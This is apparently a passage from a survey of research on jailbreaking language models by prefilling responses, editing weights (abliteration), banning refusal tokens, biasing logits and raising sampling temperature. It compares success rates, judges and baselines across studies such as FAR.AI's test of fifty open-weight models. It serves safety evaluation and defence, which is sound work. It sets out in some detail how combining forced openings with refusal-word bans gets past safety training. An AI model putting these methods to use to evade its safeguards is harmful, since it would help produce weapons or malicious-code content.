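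The two Claude models were much more resistant than the others. With adapted prefills, their answers often broke off after a few words, and Li and colleagues suspect that a separate filter was stopping them. A tester who sees only the shortened text can't tell whether an output classifier cut the answer off or the model ended it early.

In the August revision, adapted prefills exceeded 99% on several of the fourteen models. The researchers also found that the prefill made the first token a model writes after it less likely to begin a refusal and more likely to begin compliance.

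This fits the account of shallow alignment, but grammar explains some of the shift. Once a caller prefills "The" for the party bot, "Sorry" is no longer a natural next word, whatever the bot's training, but the bot may still decline. A change in the first token therefore helps explain how a prefill works, but judging whether the prefill succeeded requires the full answer.

### Prefill combined with another attack

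In the revision, adding a prefill raised the success rate of existing attacks by 10 to 15 percentage points. The April results varied more, with a fixed prefill raising the success rate of disguised requests by 6 to 15 points on five models and by 35 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar jump on a model of that name. To see how large these jumps are, suppose a prompt succeeds with probability a, a prefill succeeds with probability b, and the combination works whenever either would have worked alone. If the two are independent, the combined rate is

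1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

In both studies, the two methods together had a higher success rate than expected if they worked independently. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 rates of 48% and 36% give an expected combined rate of 67%, but the measured rate was 100%. The 2025 rates of 37.7% and 12.1% give an expected rate of 45%, but the measured rate was 72.7%.

In the 2024 test, the prompt set out a structure for the answer and the prefill began it, so the two reinforced each other. A disguised request may also help by weakening the model's internal signal of harm. Kwon found that after a noncommittal opening, models tended to refuse the requests with the stronger signal. Neither commercial test measured this signal, so this second explanation is a guess.

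A low success rate for prefilling alone can be misleading for defenders. With a fixed prefill, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave harmful answers to only 4.0% of plain requests, but adding a fixed prefill to disguised requests raised their success rate from 63.7% to 74.4%.

### Whether the interface continued the text

A prefill works only if the assistant's message stays open. If the provider's software closes it and starts a new turn, the caller may receive no error and assume the prefill worked.

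Do sorted the models by whether their interfaces accepted a prefilled response, but did not report checking whether the models continued it. The evidence varies by model.

| Model | Route | Harmful answers out of 420 | Did the model continue the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 66 (15.7%) | Unclear |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google Vertex AI | 35 (8.3%) | Probably |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | 14 (3.3%) | Depends on server settings |
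| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | 13 (3.1%) | Depends on server settings |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 6 (1.4%) | Probably not |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Self-hosted | 3 (0.7%) | Depends on server settings |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | 2 (0.5%) | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | 0 | Interface rejected the request |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | Interface rejected the request |
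| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | Interface rejected the request |

The clearest evidence against continuation is GPT-4o's sample answer. The supplied text opened a structured record and started its first field. A continuation would have filled in that field, but GPT-4o began a new record with a different field name. It seems to have processed the supplied text as an earlier message. This is only one example, but if the Azure interface always worked this way, the rates for both OpenAI models measure the effect of an invented message rather than a prefill.

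Claude 4 Sonnet probably continued the supplied text, because Anthropic documented prefilling for that generation of models. The Gemini 2.5 Flash sample fits either reading, because the supplied text ended where a new message could naturally start. On the self-hosted servers, the result depends on whether the chat template left the assistant's message open, which Do does not report.

The last three models scored zero because their interfaces blocked the request, so their scores aren't evidence about the models' training. Amazon's interface protected Llama-3.1-8B completely, while *Sockpuppetting*, a 2026 paper by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, gives a 90% success rate for a model of the same name when an attacker can try three prefills. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the prefilled message because Anthropic had withdrawn the feature.

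The earlier tests more clearly involved true prefilling, though not for every model. Andriushchenko and colleagues used Anthropic's documented prefill feature, so the models they tested with it were continuing the supplied text. Li and colleagues chose models that they say have confirmed prefill support, but they cite documentation only from Anthropic and DeepSeek, and none for the Google and OpenAI models. Affirmative text in the assistant's message had a large effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this doesn't show that the model was continuing the text, because an invented earlier message might have had a large effect too.

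### How 15.7% and 99% can both be correct

Much of the gap could come from how the researchers calculate success rates. Do's success rate is the number of harmful answers divided by all attempts, so every weak variant lowers it. Li and colleagues keep revising a prefill and count the request as a success if any round works.

Comparing the two requires knowing how many of the prompts in Do's test succeeded at least once. The write-up describes 14 variants and 30 prompts for each of two goals, which would make 840 attempts per model. The reported total is 420, which would fit 30 prompts in all, each tried with every variant. If so, the 66 harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash could have come from as few as five prompts (17%) or from all 30 (100%).

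If each attempt had an independent 15.7% chance of success, at least one of 14 attempts would succeed on about 91% of prompts. The true figure is probably lower because attempts on the same prompt are not independent, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's resistance to repeated tries showed. But with a 15.7% success rate per attempt, an attacker could still eventually succeed on most prompts.

The two studies also used different attacks. The most effective variants in Do's test used several invented messages to establish a compliant persona before adding the prefill. Another disguised the harmful request as a copying task. The 15.7% is an average over these variants and simpler openings, and Do did not adapt the wording to individual requests. The test is therefore closer to the 2025 study's fixed prefill, which had rates from 4.0% to 91.0%, than to its adapted prefill, which reached 99%.

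The researchers also made different kinds of requests. AdvBench covers many kinds of harm, while Do tested only malicious code and leaks of the system prompt. One sample success was a one-line textbook demonstration of a common web security flaw. A model might well give that answer to an ordinary question, and Do reports no run without a prefill to show how often it would.

The missing baseline matters most for the models with the lowest success rates. Do concludes that every model that accepted the prefill was at least partly vulnerable, but GPT-4o-mini had only two successes in 420 attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would produce about four false successes in that many attempts. Without a description of the judge, a rate this low can't be distinguished from zero.

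Even when the judge is known, the choice of scoring method can raise or lower the measured rate. Li and colleagues scored answers with both a model judge and a string-matching rule. With a fixed prefill, the rule gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 66.4%, while the model judge gave it 48.7%. On Gemini 2.0 Pro, the rule gave the lower rate, 28.7% against 36.5%. For prefill alone on Claude 3 Haiku, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 64% with GPT-4 as the judge and 24% with a rule-based judge.

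### Which comparisons hold

Comparisons are most reliable within a single study, where the requests and judge stay the same. The 2024 results indicate that prefilling made a large difference on Claude 3 Opus and almost none on Claude 2.0 when the long prompt was already in use. The 2025 results indicate that the two Claude models resisted fixed prefills best. That ranking applies to each model together with its interface and any filters, since the researchers couldn't test these separately.

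Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows the closest comparison between the studies. With no special prompt, a prefill succeeded on 36% of requests in the 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues and 12.1% in the 2025 study by Li and colleagues. Andriushchenko and colleagues restated each task in the prefill, while Li and colleagues used the same general opening throughout. Anthropic also released two models under this name, and Li and colleagues used the October 2024 release, while the earlier study probably used the June one. The drop could reflect better safety training, a weaker prefill or the different set of requests.

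The three tests are too different to establish a trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 48.7% with a fixed prefill in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 15.7% in 2026, but the tests used different requests and judges, and the interfaces may have used the supplied text differently. Finding out whether the newer model resists prefilling better would require running both models on the same requests with the same prefills, checking that each interface continues the text, and including a run with no prefill.

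## The 2026 study of fifty open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published a study of 50 open-weight models. They ran the models on their own machines, so they controlled the whole input and could be sure that the models were continuing the prefilled text. They also sent every request as often without a prefill as with one, so they could measure how often the models gave harmful answers anyway. Tests through commercial interfaces often leave both points in doubt.

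### Why open-weight models are always exposed

A person who runs a model locally also controls the chat template. The tokens the model receives don't show who wrote the text after the assistant-turn marker, so text the user puts there looks the same as the model's own. A developer can release the model with a prefill check or an output classifier, but the user can delete either one. Only the protection trained into the model's parameters always comes with the download.

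Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) made this argument early, in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. The attack needs only a way to get the model's next token for any input, which users have when they run any open-weight chat model on their own machine. A company that hosts the same model can prevent the attack by applying the template on its own server, as Amazon's interface did when it rejected prefills for Llama-3.1-8B.

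Vega and colleagues tested early chat models on 485 requests from AdvBench. One of the researchers read the answers from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found harmful content in 0.4% of them with no prefill, 35.3% when the prefill agreed to the request and restated it, and 90.9% when it also began the requested content. Beginning the content made no difference on Vicuna, another chat model of the time. An automated judge rated about 85% of the attacks on the seven-billion-parameter version successful with either prefill.

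### How the 2026 study worked

The 50 models came from six developers and included Llama 3 and 4, many versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, the DeepSeek-R1 family, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. Thirteen are base models. The other 37 are chat and reasoning models, which can be used to measure how well safety training withstands a prefill. The researchers compressed some of the largest models to fit them on their hardware, and did not test whether compression affects refusals.

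The main test set was ClearHarm, a list of 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons and malicious code. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) say they built it because older sets contain many requests that a model may reasonably answer. One older set, for example, asks for a bot that posts hate speech. Deleting the word "hate" makes the request acceptable, and the answer is nearly as useful for the original purpose. They therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write requests for information useful only for causing harm.

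Struppek and colleagues used 23 kinds of prefill. Some only express agreement to help, some give an invented reason why helping is acceptable, and some contain scrambled text. A model with its refusals removed wrote 20 of the kinds, and a short program produced the other three by altering existing prefills. With five variants of each kind, every tested model gave 20,585 answers with a prefill and the same number without one. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, have since used the same 23 kinds to train and test a defence.

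An attack counted as a success only if two judge models agreed that it was. One scored how helpful the answer was to an attacker, and the other only labelled the answer as harmful or not.

### Two success rates

The study's two success rates differ in how many attempts they allow per request. The best-single-strategy rate allows the five variants of the most successful kind of prefill, and the any-strategy rate allows all 115 attempts.

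Suppose one kind of opening gets the party bot to reveal the venue for six of ten guests, and another kind works for the other four. The best single strategy's success rate is 60%, and the any-strategy rate is 100%, even though neither kind works for all ten guests.

More tries alone also raise the any-strategy rate. Even with no prefill, the party bot would have about a 6% chance of revealing the venue over five independent tries and a 77% chance over 115.

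Repeating a request helps less than it would if the tries were independent, because some requests fail every time. Llama-3.1-405B gave harmful answers to 23.5% of the ClearHarm requests in its best group of five plain tries. At that rate, independent tries would have reached nearly 100% after 115 tries, but the measured figure was 67.0%. Repetition still nearly tripled the rate, so the any-strategy figures mean little without a baseline that uses the same number of plain tries.

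### Results by model

The table gives both rates for eight of the models, next to the rates for equally many tries without a prefill.

| Model | Five tries, no prefill | Best single strategy | 115 tries, no prefill | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 67.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
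| Llama-3.1-405B Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

Except on Qwen3-Next Thinking, where it was much lower, the success rate with the best single strategy ranged from 74% on GLM-4.7 to over 90% on several models. When success with any strategy counted, the rate was above 96% on seven of the eight models.

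These totals are similar, but the prefill contributed much more for some models than for others. Kimi-K2-Thinking gave harmful answers to 8.9% of the requests over 115 tries without a prefill, so prefilling accounts for nearly all of its 100%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 93.3% through repetition alone, so its 98.3% is weak evidence about prefilling. The five-try columns, which show a rise from 67.0% to 93.3%, are more informative for that model.

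Qwen3-Next Thinking looks much more robust than the other models only under the rule that both judges must accept the same answer. Its best single rate was 87.7% according to the first judge alone and 97.2% according to the second, compared with 32.4% when they had to agree, so the judges must often have accepted different answers. Without a prefill, neither judge alone put the five-try rate above 7%. Prefilling therefore works on this model, but the study doesn't show whether it works on a third of the requests or on most of them.

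The researchers repeated the test on StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 requests about topics such as fraud, hate and disinformation. The best single rate was 66.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 41.9% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, a much smaller gap than on ClearHarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues had found models harder to attack on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, but here DeepSeek-R1 was easier to attack on ClearHarm. The rates, and to some extent the ranking of models, depend on the requests.

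### Model size

Struppek and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family and found that larger ones were generally no more robust. They based this on the any-strategy rate, which is a poor measure for comparing sizes because nearly every model scores above 90%, leaving little room for a difference to appear.

The best single rate leaves more room for models to differ, and it supports the same conclusion for Llama. It was 87.2% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 91.1% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Without a prefill, the larger model was much safer, at 23.5% over five tries compared with 64.2% for the smaller one, but it lost this advantage when the caller wrote the opening of the response.

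Other families show no consistent trend with size. For Qwen3, the best single rate fell from 81.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 55.3% at 14 billion, then returned to 81.6% at 32 billion. In a later Qwen3 series trained for reasoning, the rate rose from 25.7% at 4 billion parameters to 43.0% at 235 billion. Differences in training probably matter more than size.

### Generic and specific openings

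A prefilled generic agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, averaged over six recent models. An agreement that named the request's topic succeeded on 47.1%. The three most effective kinds of prefill were more elaborate and averaged 67% to 74%. Prefills that scrambled the text did poorly.

One likely reason is that a generic agreement puts few limits on what the model says next. After a promise to help, the party bot can still offer directions to the cloakroom. If the opening mentions the venue, the bot has fewer natural ways to avoid the subject.

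Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, found a similar gap on a newer open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 100 AdvBench requests, a generic agreement succeeded 19% of the time, while one that named the topic succeeded 56% of the time.

The paper that introduced *Sockpuppetting* shows how much small changes to the prefill matter. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis made two simple variants of the standard agreement, which names the topic. One changed only the formatting, and the other dropped the words of agreement and turned the rest into a title. They tried all three versions on the first 100 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if any version worked. The combined success rate was 22% for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B.

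Combining three tries inflates a rate far less than combining 115, and on two of the models it hardly mattered. On Qwen3-8B, one variant alone reached 98%, while the standard agreement reached 61%. On Gemma, the best variant did about as well as all three together. Only Llama gained much from combining them, rising from 77% to 90%. A developer who had tested Qwen3-8B with just the standard agreement would have greatly underestimated the risk.

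Qwen3-8B was also the model least likely to comply without an attack, so a high refusal rate does not predict resistance to prefilling. Gemma resisted best, apparently because it often began to go along with the opening and then broke off to refuse, even when the result made little sense. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used a single judge model and ran each attack once per request, so differences of a few points may be noise.

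The paper also uses the word "sockpuppetting" for a second attack that takes more computation, in which a program searches for one piece of text that works on many requests when placed in the assistant's turn. It had a 71% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, 64 percentage points higher than a similar search that placed the text in the user's message. However, the two searches used different target phrases, and most of the advantage on Llama disappeared when they used the same one. The search beat simple prefills only on Gemma and took about 119 hours of processor time for the three models, compared with about seven for the entire prefill experiment, so defenders have more reason to worry about simple prefills.

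A weak prefill can make a model look safe. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried one generic prefill on Llama-3.1-8B, and its rate of harmful answers to AdvBench requests rose only from 5% to 10%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used a different judge, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 10% and 77%.

### When the model reasons first

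In their main test of reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of the reasoning stage. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful material in that stage but often refused in the final answer.

The researchers counted such answers as successes because the reasoning contained well-organised instructions or code. This makes sense when the model runs on the user's own machine, where the user can read all of its output. The rates don't apply to services that hide the reasoning, because the user might see only the refusal. The rates also mean that a developer who checks only final answers could miss most of the harm.

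GPT-OSS behaved differently. It usually wrote that the request was not allowed and then refused when its reasoning stage ran, but it had little resistance when that stage was skipped. The table gives the rates for GPT-OSS-120B over 115 tries.

| Reasoning stage | No prefill | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.6% | 25.1% |
| Skipped | 29.6% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, the prefill was in the reasoning stage in the first row and in the final answer in the second, so comparing the rows does not test reasoning alone. The left-hand column avoids this problem because it used no prefill. There, skipping the reasoning stage raised the rate from 0.6% to 29.6%, so much of this model's safety depends on its reasoning. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B followed the same pattern, with any-strategy rates of 25.7% when the stage ran and 99.4% when it did not.

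The protection was also less general than the 25% suggests. Struppek and colleagues wrote an opening specifically for GPT-OSS that left the reasoning stage in place. This opening succeeded on 92.2% of requests, although they say they did little to refine it. An opening written for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the highest success rate against that model from 32.4% to 54.8%.

Reasoning does not make every model safer. Over 115 plain tries, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83.2% of requests when it reasoned and 14.0% when it skipped the reasoning stage. GPT-OSS showed the opposite pattern. DeepSeek-R1's highest rate with any single prefill was also greater with reasoning, at 96.1% compared with 66.5%. A model can use the reasoning stage to recognise a harmful request, but it can also write the harmful answer there. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the developer trained that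 stage.

In another test of the reasoning stage, Brůna and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a complete passage of harmful reasoning and let it write what came next. This succeeded on none of the 100 requests, which seems to contradict the earlier result. But when they combined the same reasoning with a prefilled answer, the success rate rose from 19% to 65% for a generic agreement and from 56% to 76% for an agreement that named the topic.

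The two experiments are compatible. Struppek and colleagues supplied the beginning of the reasoning, and the model continued it with harmful material. Brůna and colleagues supplied reasoning that had reached its conclusion, and their judge scored only what the model added. They suggest that the model can follow a finished passage with many kinds of sentence, including a refusal, while an unfinished opening narrows its options. They did not measure the probabilities that would confirm this. An invented earlier message also leaves the model free to start afresh.

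Brůna and colleagues also tested two commercial models, imitating a reasoning passage inside the answer because the interfaces did not let callers edit the real one. The combination reached 99% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, while no method exceeded 1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored all the answers, including its own. One of the researchers rescored 100 of them by hand, and 92 of the scores matched.

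### The cost in accuracy

A prefill that gets past a refusal could also make the answer worse. To find out how much, Struppek and colleagues placed similar openings before harmless questions from two standard tests, MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems. When its reasoning stage was skipped, almost every kind of prefill lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points. The three kinds most effective on harmful requests lowered it by 17, 38 and 34 points. On the science questions, its accuracy fell by an average of 14.8 points from a baseline of 70.3%.

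Skipping the reasoning stage probably explains much of this loss, but not all of it. Every kind of prefill in this test skipped the stage, so the range of losses, from 10 to 54 points, must come from the openings themselves. The opening written for GPT-OSS, which kept the reasoning stage, led to a loss of only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science.

Most prefills reduced the two Qwen3-Next models' performance in mathematics only slightly or not at all, and the larger drops came mainly from openings that disrupted the text. An attacker therefore doesn't always have to accept a less capable model. On GPT-OSS, the general-purpose prefills that worked best on harmful requests did noticeably reduce performance, though this matters less when the answer requires only recalled facts.

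### Prefilling compared with editing the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can also change its weights. In a method called abliteration, a programmer finds the direction in the model's internal state that is most closely tied to refusal and edits the weights to remove it. The edited model refuses far less often, even without a prefill. People have published edited versions of many models, including three that Struppek and colleagues tested.

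They sent each ClearHarm request to the edited models five times. The table compares the results with prefilling on the original models.

| Model | Edited weights, five tries | Best single strategy, five tries | Any strategy, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

Struppek and colleagues conclude that the edited models roughly match prefilling when the attacker can use every strategy, but that comparison gives prefilling 23 times as many tries. With five tries each, editing beat prefilling by 4 to 8 points on two models and by 46 on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Even that comparison favors prefilling, because the researchers picked the best of the 23 prefilling strategies after seeing the results.

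GPT-5.2 compared the quality of the best prefilled answer to each request with that of the best answer from the edited model. It rated the prefilled answer higher in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, but rated the edited model's answer higher in 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Prefilling had an advantage because its best answer was chosen from up to 115 per request, so the two Qwen results are more convincing than the GPT-OSS one.

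Kuo and colleagues found a much larger gap on Llama-3.1-8B. Editing the weights succeeded on 97% of AdvBench requests, compared with 10% for their generic prefill. The comparison favoured editing because they counted a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, but tried only one prefill. In a copy of the model with extra training against tampering, a randomly chosen version of the edit succeeded on only 4% of requests. A version they had selected using separate requests succeeded on 84%, so an attacker who selects a version this way doesn't need all 96.

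The two methods can also work better together. On a three-billion-parameter Llama, using a different set of requests, the generic prefill reached 37%, editing the weights 59%, and combining the two 89%. Training an open-weight model to resist prefilling will stop only some attackers, because others can edit the weights or download an edited copy.

### What the judges could miss

All the success rates in the FAR.AI study come from judge models. Struppek and colleagues read some of the answers and found a few false positives and false negatives, but they give no error rate.

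Vega and colleagues show how large such errors can be. Their judge, Llama Guard, classified 66.2% of Llama 2's answers as harmful after the stronger of their two openings, while the human reader classified 90.9% as harmful. Llama Guard missed about a third of the harmful answers, apparently because it gave too much weight to apologies within them, and also flagged about two-thirds of the few harmless ones. The judges in the 2026 study are newer, and requiring two of them to agree should reduce false successes but also miss some real ones.

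The any-strategy rate is still sensitive to false successes, because it gives the judges 115 chances per request to make one. If both judges wrongly accepted the same harmless answer 0.5% of the time, about 44% of requests would show a false success. The baseline for Qwen3-Next Thinking suggests that such errors are rare on plain answers. Among more than 20,000 of them, the judges agreed that an answer was harmful for only one request. But they may make more mistakes on prefilled answers, which are stranger than ordinary refusals.

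The requests were mostly general questions that a model can answer from memory. Struppek and colleagues did not test specialised technical problems, which would show more clearly whether a prefilled model can help someone who already has some expertise. They expect prefilling to work on such problems too, but say the success rate and answer quality may differ.

Struppek and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required experts in sensitive fields. Vega and colleagues had noticed that some of the answers from their successful attacks were vague or possibly wrong. Struppek and colleagues expect most of theirs to be largely correct, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That assumption is reasonable for Qwen3-Next, which kept most of its accuracy after a prefill. It is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B with its reasoning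 skipped, because the prefills that produced the most harmful answers also lowered the model's mathematics score by 17 to 38 points.

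## Experiments with banned tokens, logit bias, sampling settings and forced formats

A prefill supplies the opening words of the model's response. Banned tokens, logit bias and sampling settings instead change which words the model can generate and how likely each one is. A forced format can do either. Researchers have tested these controls much less than prefills, and mostly on open-weight models that they ran themselves.

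### Why banning a few words often fails

When a caller bans a set of tokens B, the software drops them and rescales the rest:

P′(token) = P(token) / (1 − P(B)).

Banning a token raises the probability of every remaining token in proportion to the probability it already had, so most of the freed probability goes to other ways of refusing. Suppose the party bot has three ways to decline instead of one. It opens with "Sorry" 70% of the time, "I" 20%, "Unfortunately" 8.2% and "The" 1.8%. As before, it names the venue only after "The", and then 70% of the time.

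| Banned openings | Answer opens with "The" | Bot reveals the venue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| "Sorry" | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| "Sorry" and "I" | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| All three | 100% | 70% |

Banning the bot's most common refusal raises the leak rate by only three percentage points. Most of the effect comes from the last ban, so a caller who leaves even an uncommon refusal unbanned gains little.

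Real models also refuse in several ways. In *Uncovering Logit Suppression Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted the refusals of five open-weight chat models by their first ten tokens. On average, 54% opened by saying that the model could not help, 33% by saying what the model is, and only 9% with an apology. None of Mistral-7B's refusals opened with an apology, compared with 23% of Llama 2 7B's. A ban on apologies would therefore have little effect on most of these models. But four categories covered 99% of the refusals, so a longer list of banned openings could catch most of them.

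Even a carefully built list of refusal openings misses some refusals. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, compiled such lists for seven open-weight models to detect refusals rather than to ban the openings. They started from a standard list and added openings from each model's own refusals. The lists still missed 2.5% of refusals from Llama 3.1 and 20.3% from Qwen2.5. Most of the missed answers deflected the question, pushed back or refused in unlisted words. Banning everything on the list would push a model towards these answers, and the ban would also miss alternative spellings of the banned words.

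Unlike a prefill, a ban applies to the whole answer, so it can also block a refusal that would have come several sentences in. But this means a broad ban also interferes with ordinary text, because almost any long answer needs the words that refusals use. If a caller bans "I" and "not", the party bot can no longer write "I think it starts at seven" or tell a guest not to bring a present.

### Suppression combined with a forced opening

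Li, Liu and colleagues built a two-stage tool called Vulmine. The first stage raises the logits of chosen tokens until the model must produce an affirmative opening, which has the same effect as a prefill. The second stage bans refusal words over the next few tokens and forces a random choice among the most likely remaining tokens. The researchers also tested each stage alone on harmful requests from AdvBench. The table gives the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

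| Model | Request only | Forced opening only | Suppression stage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 37.7% | 17.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 35.8% | 22.7% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 8.1% | 75.7% | 34.6% | 90.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 96.7% | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1% | 96.7% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| Average | 4.9% | 68.5% | 52.5% | 95.7% |

The suppression stage mattered most on the two Llama 2 models, where neither stage alone got past 38%. This is probably because these models often went back to refusing after the forced opening, and the bans then blocked the refusal. On Mistral and Llama 3, the forced opening was almost enough by itself.

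The 52.5% success rate reflects more than the effect of banned tokens, because the suppression stage also steers the answer through its random choices, and Vulmine prepares 2,000 variants for each request and stops at the first that works. Small judging errors add up over that many variants. If the judges wrongly accepted one harmless answer in 1,000, and their errors were independent, 2,000 variants would produce a false success on 86% of requests. The researchers required two judge models to agree, one on harm and one on relevance. They cite a detection rate of nearly 100% on toxic text for the harm judge, but this does not show how often it flags harmless text.

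In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against a similar combination, forcing an affirmative opening and penalising refusal words during decoding. On 520 AdvBench requests, the combination succeeded 92.6% of the time on Llama-2-7B, 89.3% on Llama-3.2-3B and 94.7% on Mistral-7B, compared with 0%, 6.2% and 36.2% for plain requests. They did not test the two parts separately, so these results can't show how much the word penalties contributed.

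Their sample answers suggest that bans make the model's writing worse. Under attack, Llama 2 ran words together, dropped letters and misspelt common words, but its ordinary refusals in the same paper don't have these errors. The errors also appear in harmless answers from a model trained with the defence, so they come from the altered decoding and not from the harmful content. Banning pieces of words would produce errors like these, because the model has to spell words without those pieces. However, there are only a handful of samples, and the researchers did not measure fluency.

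### Banning one token in one place

A ban does less damage if it applies at a single position. Dam, Knochelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Derailing Non-Answers via Logit Suppression at Output Subspace Boundaries*, tried this on four smaller models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The researchers noticed that when these models declined a politically sensitive question, they usually wrote a particular formatting token immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning stage. The models then skipped the reasoning and refused or answered evasively.

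Dam and colleagues banned that token at that one position and changed nothing else. They used 155 prompts, some about Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang and others on broader topics, such as China's internet controls. GPT-4o mini sorted the answers into categories. The share of substantive answers rose, and the models wrote relevant, coherent reasoning much more often. The paper presents these gains in charts and significance tests. Scores on standard benchmarks did not get worse.

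The ban also produced more empty answers, in which the model reasoned about the question and then stopped. To prevent this, the researchers also banned the token that ends the answer from appearing immediately after the reasoning. This usually produced more substantive answers, but sometimes the model gave a refusal or an official talking point, so the first ban had not removed its tendency to avoid the subject.

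These prompts were about politics, not weapons or crime, and the models' refusals followed an unusually regular pattern. The experiment shows that one token can matter a great deal when nearly all of a model's refusals include it, but not that other models have such a token.

A developer can train a model to use a special token that controls refusal. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin every answer with either a refusal token or a response token. The software produces the refusal token only if its probability exceeds a threshold T, so raising T lowers the refusal rate without retraining. Separate tokens for different kinds of refusal let a developer adjust each kind independently. The researchers tested the method on 1,000 queries that the model should decline, many of them unanswerable rather than harmful, and 379 that it should answer.

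The special token makes a refusal very likely but does not guarantee one. A provider would also have to exclude the token from logit bias, because any outside caller who could bias it would have the same control over refusals as the developer.

Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse but not its ability to produce refusal words. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), an abliterated Llama 3 8B could still write out a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to repeat one. A ban on refusal words blocks the words but leaves the tendency in place. Dam and colleagues acknowledge that abliteration works much better than their own method, though it requires access to the model's parameters.

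### Temperature and repeated tries

Sampling settings change how often any unlikely token appears, including one that begins an answer instead of a refusal.

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and MPT families under 49 sampling settings. Temperature and top-p each ranged from 0.05 to 1, and top-k from 1 to 500. In their strongest results, the rate of harmful answers rose from as low as 0% to more than 95%. They generated answers under many settings and kept the most promising, so the increase reflects repeated tries as well as the settings themselves. They did not test temperatures above 1, so the results do not show the effect of very random sampling. Rachidy and colleagues note that the same researchers also tried banning a list of refusal words.

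The party bot shows how temperature and repetition combine. Return to the simpler bot, which opens with either "Sorry" or "The". Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lifts "The" from 1.8% to 11.9%, and the chance of a leak on each try from 1.3% to 8.3%. Over 20 tries, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 0.0126)^20 ≈ 22% at temperature 1, and

1 − (1 − 0.0834)^20 ≈ 82% at temperature 2.

The calculation assumes that temperature affects only the first token. But a higher temperature also makes the rest of the answer more random, so the bot may name the wrong venue or produce nonsense.

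The bot's logit gap of 4 is also small. Li and Liu measured a larger one in a one-billion-parameter Llama. Even at temperature 2, the odds against that model's most likely agreement token are about 570 to 1, so 20 tries have only a 3.5% chance of producing at least one response that opens with it.

Howard and colleagues measured the effect on seven real models. For each model, they took the prompts it refused when it always chose the most likely token, then drew ten random answers to each prompt at each of three temperatures. The table gives the share of these prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal.

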